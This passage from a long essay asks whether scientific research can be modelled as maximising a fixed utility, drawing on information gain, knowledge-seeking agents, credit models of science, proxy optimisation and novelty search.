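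In a review posted under Demski's essay, the reviewer agrees that changing ontologies are a real problem but thinks the framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to specify what language the agent uses to describe events and how her utilities should change as she learns. The reviewer argues that *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a development of the worst-case reasoning described earlier, can handle changes of ontology while keeping a utility function. But it has restrictive conditions of its own and replaces ordinary expected utility with worst-case expectations.

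### Choosing for a self with different values

Doing research may also change what researchers value. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it and changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences are a problem for decision theory because people cannot know beforehand what the experience will be worth to them and may judge it afterwards by different values.

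Not knowing what an experience will be like seems a less serious problem for research. One reply to Paul is that it seems rational to look into a mystery box if everyone who has looked enjoyed it, even though nobody can describe the experience. Paul answers that choosing this way ignores what the experience will be like for the person herself, which matters when she is deciding what kind of life to lead. But a laboratory can value a new superconductor without caring what it feels like to discover one.

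The change in values applies more directly. A chemist who spends ten years in a new field will probably come to care about its problems and adopt its standards. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a writer who knows that writing her novel will raise her literary standards so far that she will no longer think it any good. A mathematician who learns to write more rigorous proofs may come to think the same of her earlier ones.

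Pettigrew considers the idea that such changes are only apparent. Someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only its source changes. A fixed utility for pleasure explains both choices. Pettigrew accepts this explanation for ice cream, but sees two problems with extending it to all values by supposing that people always value getting whatever they prefer at the time. On this view, there is no value in working towards something a person wants now but will no longer care about when she gets it. The view also makes changing one's values too easy to justify, since anyone who could come to want what she will get anyway should do so.

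Another proposal is to use higher-order preferences, which are preferences about preferences. A chemist who wishes she cared more about medicine could let that wish guide her choice of field. But her higher-order preferences may change too, and appealing to still higher ones could lead to an infinite regress.

Pettigrew's own solution distinguishes the values a person has at each time from the utilities she should use to make decisions. Those utilities are a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities, which Pettigrew combines with her present probabilities. Suppose the chemist now values staying in her field at 10 and moving at 4. Her values will not change if she stays, but if she moves, she will come to value the move at 12. If we ignore her past values and give her present values a weight of $w$ and her future values a weight of $1-w$, staying is worth 10 and moving is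 worth $4w + 12(1-w)$. She should move only if $w$ is below one quarter.

Pettigrew's weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves can give a chemist a fixed utility function for making decisions while her values change, provided that she sets the weights in advance and can predict her later values. Paul objects that this treats a person's future self like someone else, and that it assumes the utilities of different selves are on a common scale. Scientific discovery adds a further difficulty. Pettigrew's examples, such as having a child or joining the police, mostly involve people who can already describe the options that their later selves will value differently. A chemist in 1900 could not have predicted how much her later self would care about isotopes, so she could not have included that preference in the average.

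## Whether knowledge or credit can serve as the utility

A chemist in 1900 could not have known that she would come to care about isotopes, but she could have said she wanted to learn as much as possible about neon, and she could have kept that goal after physicists discovered isotopes. If researchers ultimately want knowledge, research may have a fixed utility, and a contract for pure neon is only a means to knowledge. To test this idea, we need a way to measure knowledge.

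### How much an experiment teaches

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring what an experiment teaches by how much it reduces an agent's uncertainty. Good's theorem treats information as a means to better choices, but by Lindley's measure an experiment can be worth running even if no choice depends on it. Uncertainty here is *entropy*, which for hypotheses with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ is

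$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to single one out. The *information gain* from a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, and the expected information gain of an experiment is the average over its possible results.

Suppose a test comes out positive under two of the four hypotheses and negative under the other two. Either result leaves two equally likely hypotheses, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, so the test yields 1 bit of information. Now suppose the laboratory watches a source of random noise that shows one of 16 patterns, all equally likely whichever hypothesis is true. Nobody can predict the pattern, but seeing it doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis, so the observation yields no information about them.

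Boley uses an equivalent formula that makes the reason clear:

$$\text{expected gain} = H(\text{result}) - E\left[H(\text{result} \mid \text{true hypothesis})\right]$$

This is how unpredictable the result is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the test and 4 − 4 = 0 bits for the noise. If the test gave the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, it would yield 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

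Some laboratory software maximises information gain. Boley describes one such program, which maps the shapes (spheres, worms or vesicles) that certain polymers form under different conditions. The program that searched for perovskites is rewarded for beating the best result so far. A third program, which looks for new porous crystals, is rewarded for each new combination of ingredients and target structure. All three choose experiments by expected reward, but somebody had to decide which reward suited each project.

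Lindley proved that expected information gain is never negative, but a particular result can still increase uncertainty. If a chemist is 99 per cent sure of a theory and a result leaves her 50 per cent sure, her entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, although she has learned something important. *Bayesian surprise* avoids this problem by measuring how far the result moves her probabilities, which is 2.3 bits in this case. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare ontologies. Bayesian surprise and the reduction in entropy have the same average over all possible results, so an agent planning a single experiment would make the same choice with either.

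### Surprise, prediction error and compression

Information gain is easily confused with simpler measures of how unexpected an observation is. One is Shannon *surprise*, $-\log_2 P(\text{result})$, which is high for any improbable result. Another is prediction error, such as the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong.

| What the agent observes | Expected information gain | Expected surprise | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
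|---|---|---|---|
| The test that halves four hypotheses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Random noise with 16 patterns | 0 | 4 bits | 94% |
| A clock that the agent fully understands | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that maximises surprise or prediction error will therefore prefer the noise to the test. AI researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because such an agent could watch static for ever. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let an agent that sought prediction errors change the channel. The agent took much longer to learn to reach the maze's goal than it did without the television.

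Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed rewarding the learner's improvement instead. His *compression progress* is the number of bits the learner saves when it finds a shorter way to store everything it has observed. Storing the first thousand square numbers at 20 bits each takes 20,000 bits, but a learner that notices the rule can replace them with a very short program. Static gives no reward because it never becomes more compressible, and a clock stops giving reward once the learner has understood it.

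Unlike expected information gain, compression progress can reward thinking about old data. A mathematician who notices a pattern in her notes makes progress without new observations, while an ideal Bayesian would already have known the pattern. But the measure depends on the learner's abilities. A learner that initially stores data inefficiently has more room to improve, and may earn more reward than a better learner for reaching the same understanding.

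### Agents that want only to learn

The idealised agent AIXI normally needs a teacher to define its rewards. To make it seek knowledge instead, Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) replaces those rewards with a utility for making observations that the agent had thought improbable. This works in a deterministic world, because the agent can only fail to predict something there if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that in deterministic, computable worlds the agent's performance approaches the best possible by its own standard. AIXI has no such guarantee, since it may stop exploring too soon.

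In a partly random environment, the 2011 agent mistakes noise for information. Orseau said in an interview that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever" (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter therefore changed the utility to information gain (2013, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*). They proved that the new agent does not treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

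Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared approximations of both kinds of agent in a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. One tile gave a reward at random, 75 per cent of the time. In some runs the agents knew everything except where this tile was, so once they found it they had nothing left to learn. The agents that sought improbable observations stayed there, because the rewards were the only unpredictable thing in the maze, while the agent that sought information gain left. In other runs the agents also had to learn the layout, and the information-seeking agent explored considerably more of it than the others. In one run it found the reward tile early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

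Orseau also thinks that knowledge is harder to fake than reward. A laboratory can short-circuit the meter that measures its reward, but an agent gains no knowledge by planting information for itself to find, because it already knows what it planted.

Expected information gain passes the test for a fixed utility, since someone can write it down before the research and it rules out watching static. However, *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that knowledge in this sense is an objective quantity only once someone has chosen a set of hypotheses and a prior. For example, the food inspector left contaminated test strips out of her hypotheses. She began with 1 bit of uncertainty about the kitchen and ended with almost none. If the strips were contaminated and the kitchen was careful, she gained nearly a full bit by becoming almost certain of something false.

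Entropy also works badly as a measure of knowledge when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. Suppose an agent has four equally likely hypotheses, thinks of four more, and considers all eight equally likely. Its entropy rises from 2 bits to 3, so by this measure it has lost one bit of knowledge. Measuring only once the list of hypotheses is complete would avoid this problem, but it would give researchers no reason to look for theories that nobody has thought of, which is often the most valuable thing they do.

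### AutoDiscovery

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian surprise to direct research with no set question. The system gives a language model a dataset, and the model proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them and interprets the results. A hypothesis earns a reward if the result changes the model's belief about whether the hypothesis is true.

To measure the model's belief in the hypothesis, the system asks it whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times without the result and then 30 times with it. Suppose it answers "true" 24 times before and 3 times after. The system starts from a uniform prior and counts every answer from both rounds as an observation, so the model's average belief falls from 25/32, or 78 per cent, to 28/62, or 45 per cent. Because this crosses 50 per cent, the hypothesis earns a reward of 1. The rule is crude because it ignores the size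 of the change. A fall from 97 to 52 per cent earns nothing, while one from 53 to 48 per cent earns the full reward. In February 2026 the developers replaced it with a reward that grows with the change in average belief.

The system arranges hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on the results along its branch. It chooses where to extend the tree by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method familiar from game-playing programs, which scores a branch by

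$$\text{average reward so far} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where $N$ counts the visits to the branch, $N_{\text{parent}}$ counts the visits to the point it grows from, and $C$ sets how much the system explores. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the parent has had 100 visits. A branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits scores 1.08, and one with a single surprise in 5 visits scores 1.56, so the system tries the less familiar branch next.

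Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. Twenty came from two existing collections for testing AI data analysis, and one described brain donors at different stages of Alzheimer's disease. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the system found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than simpler searches, such as proposing each hypothesis independently or always extending the most successful branch. It did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the system did no better than always extending the most successful branch.

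Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with advanced degrees in science or engineering to rate findings from four of the datasets, and compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards based on prompting the model directly for an evaluation.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's opinion of how surprising it is | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
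| Model's opinion of how interesting it is | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's opinion of how useful it is | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The advantage in surprise is very large, but the exact figure is unreliable. The scores for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.62, which cannot average 0.67. The raters also did not need to be specialists in the dataset's field.

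The other two columns matter more for the proposal that research maximises knowledge. Findings chosen for Bayesian surprise were no more interesting or useful to people than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Another possible explanation is that surprise is different from worth, and the system found more surprising results without finding more worthwhile ones.

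### Truths not worth knowing

The main objection to knowledge as the utility is that many truths are not worth knowing. The last three digits of a furnace's serial number have 1,000 possible values, so reading them could yield almost 10 bits, while learning whether a vaccine works yields at most 1 bit. Even the noisy television can yield a lot of knowledge if the agent's hypotheses are about which patterns appeared on the screen today. An agent that only has hypotheses about vaccines will ignore serial numbers, but that is because somebody has already decided which questions matter.

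The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science aims at *significant* truths, and that their significance comes from people's practical needs and curiosity. He compares science to map-making. There is no ideal map that shows everything, and a good map of an underground railway can distort distances because its users want to know where to change trains.

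A defender can answer by giving each question a weight and having the agent maximise the weighted sum of information gains. If the vaccine question has a weight of 1,000 and the serial number a weight of zero, the agent will test the vaccine. The utility is fixed if someone sets the weights in advance. But the weights determine most of what the agent does, and information theory does not supply them.

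Philosophers discuss a similar problem when they ask which ideas merit *pursuit*. Charles Sanders Peirce argued that scientists should sometimes test an improbable hypothesis first because testing it takes little money, time or effort. Larry Laudan later distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it, since a scientist can reasonably work on a theory she doesn't yet believe. Both points fit expected utility well, because a project's value depends on the resources it requires and its possible benefits as well as its chance of success. However, it is difficult to determine how valuable those benefits would be.

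In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi examines AI systems that try to predict which ideas scientists will find promising. For one system, 110 research group leaders rated how interesting they found 4,400 computer-generated ideas, and gave nearly a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5. The developers then trained programs to predict these ratings. Khosrowi objects that an idea may be popular because it is well funded or because the right people know each other, so a correct prediction that scientists will pursue it does not show that they should. And if scientists follow the system's advice, its predictions may come true even when the ideas are bad.

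Khosrowi doubts that people can always set the goals and leave the machine to find the best way to pursue them, because people often work out their goals during the research. For example, engineers began to study algorithmic fairness after they encountered problems of bias in machine learning and had to decide how to weigh them. In such cases, the weights in the utility function would depend partly on what the research found.

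### One score or six

In *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, Obayashi, Kawagoe and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem of weights in practice. They placed 99 papers on aerodynamics on a two-dimensional map, with similar papers close together, and looked for gaps that might suggest new research. They scored 441 points on the map by six measures, including how far a point is from existing papers, how well nearby papers support it, and whether it lies between different areas of research.

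They had first combined the six measures into one score, with weights from 0.05 to 0.25, but found no scientific basis for the weights, which they call "normative rather than learned". They then looked for points that were *non-dominated*, meaning that no other point was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. There were 139 of these, almost a third of the map.

A single score can always rank the 139 points, but which one comes top depends on how the score weighs one measure against another. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.3 for support, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first wins by 0.60 to 0.55, but if support gets 70 per cent of the weight, the first loses by 0.48 to 0.61.

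Obayashi and colleagues reduced the list to 19 by dropping two measures they considered checks on reliability, then to 16 by excluding points that were too close to existing papers or too far from them. These decisions were sensible but were also judgements about what matters. The study is weaker evidence about discovery itself, because its candidates are places on a map of 99 papers, not tested hypotheses. Using more measures also tends to leave more candidates non-dominated, so the share of one third depends partly on how many the study used.

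### When maximising a proxy does harm

If nobody can write down the true value of research, an agent could maximise a proxy, such as bits of information or the number of papers. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when this does harm, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has several features, each with a lowest possible level, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. The proxy depends on only some of these features. Maximising it eventually drives every other feature to its lowest level, because any resources still supporting those features could be used to raise the proxy instead.

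This is harmful only under further conditions, and Neth proposes two.

- **Minimal Balance.** In every state with the highest true value, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then cannot give the best result.
- **Actual Balance.** Some missing feature is above its lowest level now, and reducing it to that level would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

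Suppose a department's research has a true value of $x + y$, where $x$ measures how many papers it publishes and $y$ how significant they are. Neither can fall below zero, and limited time requires $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The highest possible value is about 6.64, with 3.32 of each. If the department maximises the number of papers instead, it gets $x$ at 4.25 and $y$ at zero, for a value of 4.25. A department that started with 3 of each therefore falls from 6 to 4.25. One that started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25, so even this bad proxy helps it slightly. Minimal Balance holds for both departments, but Actual Balance holds only for the one that started with 3 of each.

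With the proxy, each department falls 2.39 short of the best possible result. Finding out the true value and maximising it would therefore be worth up to 2.39 to each department, if anyone could do it.

The theorem describes the eventual result of maximising a proxy, but the proxy may work well for years before the harm begins. Neth suggests maximising a proxy only until things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better one. This seems sensible for a research department, but someone has to notice that the work is getting worse while the proxy is still rising. The department is then relying on a judgement of value that nobody has been able to write down, so it is not following a fixed utility.

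### Credit and the division of labour

Scientists also want credit from their colleagues, in the form of citations, prizes and jobs. Credit is easier to count than significance, and a scientist who wants it has a reason to care what others are working on. Kitcher used this incentive in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) to explain how a community might spread its efforts over several methods even when everyone agrees which is most promising.

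Suppose ten scientists want to solve the same problem. Method A is sound with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.3, and they can't both be sound. If a method is sound, each scientist using it has an independent 20 per cent chance of success. With $n$ scientists on A and $m$ on B, the chances of success are

$$p_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.8^n), \qquad p_B(m) = 0.3\,(1 - 0.8^m)$$

Each extra scientist on a method adds less than the one before, so at some point the community gains more by assigning the next one to B than to A. The first scientist to succeed wins the only prize, and everyone using the same method has the same chance of winning it. A scientist on A therefore wins with probability $p_A(n)/n$, and one on B with probability $p_B(m)/m$.

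| Scientists on A and B | How this could come about | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | Everyone uses the method most likely to be sound | 53.6% |
| 9 and 1 | Everyone seeks the best chance of the prize | 57.9% |
| 7 and 3 | A director maximises the chance of success | 62.1% |

One scientist moves to B to improve her chance of credit, because she has a 6.0 per cent chance of the prize there and would have only 5.4 per cent as the tenth person on A. A second scientist would not follow, since two people on B would have a 5.4 per cent chance each and those on A already have 5.8 per cent. Kitcher argued that a community of people who want credit can do better than one whose members all follow the best-supported method. The community in this example does better, though not as well as it could.

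In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that science gives nearly all the credit to whoever is first because a second discovery of the same thing usually benefits society very little. Suppose a strong programme has an 80 per cent chance of success and a weak one 40 per cent, independently, and that if both succeed, each is equally likely to be first. Rewarding every success would give the strong programme twice the expected credit of the weak one. Under the priority rule, their chances of being first are 64 and 24 per cent, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. The priority rule therefore draws more people to the strong programme, which Strevens argues is the better allocation when only the first success matters.

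### How often scientists take risks

These models assume that scientists respond to credit. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, looked for evidence of this in millions of biomedical abstracts from 1934 to 2008. They built a network of chemicals, linking two if a paper had studied them together. A paper could introduce a new chemical, make a new link between known ones, or return to an existing link.

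More than 60 per cent of the papers made no new links, and the mix of strategies changed little over the decades. Innovative papers were more likely to become highly cited, but Foster and colleagues concluded that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. They had to infer that risk because a database of published papers does not include failed projects, so this conclusion is less certain than the counts.

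If they are right, a scientist who maximises expected citations should mostly avoid risky topics, and most scientists do. Expected citations don't explain why others choose risky topics. Foster and colleagues, who studied winners of scientific prizes, suggest that some people occasionally gamble on an extraordinary success. Suppose a safe project has a 90 per cent chance of producing a paper with 20 citations, and a risky one has a 50 per cent chance of producing a paper with 30. The safe project yields 18 citations on average and the risky one 15. But if the risky project has one chance in 1,000 of winning a major prize and the safe one has one in 10,000, a scientist who cares enough about prizes will choose the risky one.

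Credit can thus explain both choices, so it predicts what a scientist will do only if we specify beforehand how much she values a prize compared with a steady supply of papers. A curious scientist who cared about neither might make the same choice as one gambling on a prize, and we could not tell them apart from the published record.

### Maximising scientists and maximising communities

Even if every scientist maximises her own utility, the community may not maximise anything that its members want. In the example with two methods, each of the ten scientists maximises her own chance of the prize, but the community's chance of success is 57.9 per cent when it could be 62.1. The scientists don't maximise their total credit either. Because there is only one prize, their chances of winning it add up to the chance that someone succeeds, so their average chance would be higher with seven on A and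 three on B. But that arrangement would not last, because each scientist on B would have a 4.9 per cent chance of the prize and could raise it to 6.2 by moving to A.

The community does maximise a function, but it measures neither knowledge nor credit, and no scientist has any reason to care about it. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that people in situations like this can reach a stable arrangement by maximising a particular function. If the scientists here joined their methods one at a time, each would have some chance of the prize at the moment of joining, and the function is the sum of those chances. It is highest with nine scientists on A and one on B. The function passes the test for a fixed utility because it could be written down in advance and used to predict the allocation.

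Communities can also fail to have consistent preferences. Suppose the three members of a funding panel rank projects A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the panel decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, so no utility function over the three projects represents them.

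If scientists chose topics by habit, and those whose habits led to few publications lost their jobs, those who remained would look as if they were maximising publications. A stable pattern across millions of papers is therefore good evidence about what the institutions of science reward, but much weaker evidence that individual scientists weigh probabilities and utilities when they choose topics.

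## Whether search does better without a set objective

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that people may be more likely to reach an ambitious goal if they search without aiming at it. On their view, even researchers who agreed on what to maximise and could measure it would often be wrong to judge each step by how much closer it brought them to the goal.

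### Deceptive objectives

Lehman and Stanley call an objective *deceptive* if a search that follows it is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They illustrate this with a finger trap, a woven tube that holds a finger in each end and tightens when the person tries to pull her fingers out. She can free herself only by first pushing them further in, which seems to make things worse.

1. A search for a distant goal needs some way to decide which intermediate results to build on.
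2. The usual way is to keep the results that come closest to the goal.
3. In hard problems, the results that eventually lead to the goal, which they call *stepping stones*, often do not resemble it. The search therefore throws them away.
4. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify the stepping stones in advance and reward them.
5. So for ambitious goals, it may be better to keep whatever is new than whatever is close.

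The companion chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) adds that an ambitious objective gives the search less information about which way to go.

Superconductors are a real example of premise 3. The first materials to superconduct above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen were copper oxides. Some of their closest chemical relatives are insulators that become superconductors only when chemists slightly change their composition. A laboratory that kept only its best conductors would have discarded those insulators.

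### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is a kind of evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. Normally a candidate's score measures how close it comes to the goal. In *novelty search*, the score measures how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already seen. If the candidates are programs that steer a robot through a maze, the method works like this:

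1. **Run each program and record its behaviour.** The experimenter decides what counts as behaviour. In the maze it is the place where the robot ends up.
2. **Compare it with other behaviours.** These include the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were new when they appeared.
3. **Calculate its novelty,** which is the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

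4. **Add it to the archive** if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. **Copy the most novel programs with random changes,** and start again.

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest neighbour of $x$. If $k$ is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the novelty is 2. Once several robots have stopped in the same corner, another that stops there scores close to zero. The goal does not affect the score, but the experimenter still checks whether any robot has reached it so that the search can stop.

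### Robots in mazes

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes, one medium and one hard, both with dead ends near the goal. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network controlled it. The experiment compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and with one that chose at random which robots to copy. All three used the same evolutionary algorithm, which starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

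| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | solved in 40 of 40 runs | solved in 40 of 40 runs | solved in 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random, because robots collected in the dead ends.

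They also tested a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the other search walked 6.8. Novelty search keeps a robot that falls over in a new way, even though it is useless as a walker, and once the new ways of falling run out, a robot has to stay upright to do something new.

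How well novelty search works depends on how the experimenter describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its final distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots on opposite sides of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the search treated them as the same and lost some of the stepping stones. But novelty search solved the maze consistently with a much coarser description, which divided the maze into four squares and recorded only the square where the robot ended.

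### Picbreeder

Stanley's other main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures. A small neural network generates each picture. The visitor picks the pictures she likes, the site shows her altered copies, and other people can continue from whatever she publishes. Visitors have bred recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars this way. Stanley himself bred a car without setting out to, from a picture of an alien's face whose eyes turned into the wheels.

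Researchers then took pictures from the site as targets and ran an evolutionary search that rewarded resemblance to them. In workshop slides, Stanley calls the results after 30,000 generations "terrible". He thinks the search did badly because the pictures that led to the skull did not look like one, and people had kept them for being interesting in other ways. He also thinks a better measure of resemblance would make the results worse.

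This is good evidence that resemblance can be a poor guide, but the comparison favours the visitors. The researchers chose the skull as a target after somebody had bred it. Any striking picture would have counted as a success for the visitors, whereas the computer had to reach one in particular. In a fair test, the researchers would choose the target first and then count how often visitors who knew nothing about it happened to breed it. They might almost never do so. Picbreeder therefore supports searching without a target when many different results would be welcome, but it is weaker evidence for doing so when someone needs a cure for one disease.

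### What novelty search maximises

Novelty search has its own objective. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and someone could write down the formula for $\rho$ as a utility function before the search. Maximising $\rho$ also rules out a good deal of behaviour, such as sending robot after robot into the same corner. The formula therefore seems to pass the test for a fixed utility.

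The utility has to cover the history of the search, though, because an outcome's novelty depends on what came before it. The first robot to reach a corner scores highly, but the hundredth scores almost nothing for doing the same thing. This is no obstacle in principle, since utility functions can cover whole histories. But novelty search is not an expected utility maximiser in the full sense, because it assigns no probabilities and copies whatever is most novel now without working out which choice would bring the most novelty later.

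The maze experiments compare two things to maximise, and novelty, the less obvious one, does better. They do not show that search works best when it maximises nothing, because random choice, the closest thing to that in the experiments, did much worse than novelty search in both mazes.

### When almost everything is new

The last row of the maze table shows how novelty search can fail. With two outer walls removed, robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every slightly different direction led somewhere new. The search kept rewarding these robots, although they had learned nothing about the maze. It solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The search that aimed at the goal solved it in 2, and the difference is not statistically significant.

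Suppose the inside of a maze has 100 distinguishable places and the outside has 9,900. A search that covered them all evenly would spend 99 per cent of its time outside. Much of science looks more like this open maze than like the enclosed one. A laboratory could make a new mixture of chemicals every day for ever, just by changing the proportions, without learning anything of interest.

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge the problem. They recommend novelty search for problems where physics or walls limit what a candidate can do, and suggest that elsewhere a candidate should have to meet some minimum standard before its novelty counts. This seems right, but setting that standard again requires a judgement about what matters. They also observe that novelty search can go on forever in a solved maze, producing robots that stop in slightly different places, which a human observer would find underwhelming.

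The No Free Lunch theorem implies that novelty search is no better than any other method when averaged over every possible function. Novelty search does well in enclosed mazes because a robot that can reach a new place has usually learned something that helps its descendants reach others.

### A maximiser that can see the detour

Suppose a search can keep only one of two robots. The first stops 5 metres from the exit, behind a wall, and its descendants have a 1 per cent chance of getting out. The second stops 60 metres away in the right corridor, and its descendants have a 20 per cent chance. If getting out has a utility of 1 and everything else has 0, keeping the first robot has an expected utility of 0.01 and keeping the second has 0.2. A maximiser therefore keeps the second, even though it is much further from the exit.

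Expected utility theory therefore does not justify the method that failed in the mazes. That method maximised closeness to the exit, which nobody wanted for its own sake and which was a bad estimate of the chance of getting out. Our laboratory likewise had good reason to make measurement M, because it showed which project to try even though it improved no compound.

People with a fixed goal do sometimes take such detours. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller were looking for superconductors with higher critical temperatures when they discovered the first copper-oxide superconductor in 1986. Müller had a theoretical reason to think some oxides might work, so they searched among oxides even though most of their colleagues considered them unpromising.

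The 1 and 20 per cent are difficult to estimate. Someone with a map of the maze could do it, but she would hardly need to search. Lehman and Stanley can reply that nobody has anything like a map for the most ambitious goals, so a maximiser's estimates would be guesses. I think this is the strongest part of their case. It makes novelty a reasonable rule of thumb when researchers cannot tell which results will prove useful but can tell which ones are different. The goal still matters, because researchers who learn more about the maze should start using what they know.

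Combining novelty search with an objective often works better than using either alone. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find rough solutions and an objective to refine them. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better".

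### Why it can pay to tolerate failure

Economists have reached part of Lehman and Stanley's conclusion without giving up the objective. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso models a researcher who works for two periods. In each period she can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk, and her funder cannot see which she chooses. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, it looks better than the known one.

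For example, suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 35 per cent chance of being one that always succeeds, and otherwise it never does. A researcher who tries it and fails can go back to the known method in the second period, if she still has funding. Leaving out shirking, the table gives the expected number of successes that count in her favour:

| Funding rule | Known method in both periods | New method first |
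|---|---|---|
| Every success counts, and funding always continues | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Every success counts, but funding ends after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Only second-period success counts, and funding always continues | 0.50 | 0.675 |

A funder who wants as many successes as possible should want a researcher to try the new method first, since that gives 1.025 successes on average. But if the funder cuts off people who fail early, the researcher does better with the known method. Rewarding only later success gives the researcher a much stronger reason to try the new one.

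Manso proved that the best way to motivate innovation in the full model is to reward long-term success and tolerate, or even reward, early failure. Early success is more likely with the known method, so a large reward for it would discourage the researcher from trying the new one. Job security and prompt feedback also help.

Everyone in Manso's model maximises expected utility, and the objective never changes. The harm comes from judging the researcher too early, much as with the robots that were heading the right way but were not yet close. However, the researcher already knows that the new method exists and assigns a probability to its working. The model shows why she might try a new method she has thought of, but it does not cover how anyone thinks of one.

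### Scientists with longer and freer funding

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect among biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in the United States funds people, not particular projects. During the study period, it appointed scientists for five years at a time, was lenient at their first review, and phased out the money if it did not renew them. The usual grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were shorter, paid for a project whose aims the scientist had set out beforehand, and were hard to renew after a failure.

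HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing them with average ones would show little. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the HHMI investigators', and then compared how each group's output changed after the time of appointment. They estimated these effects of an HHMI appointment:

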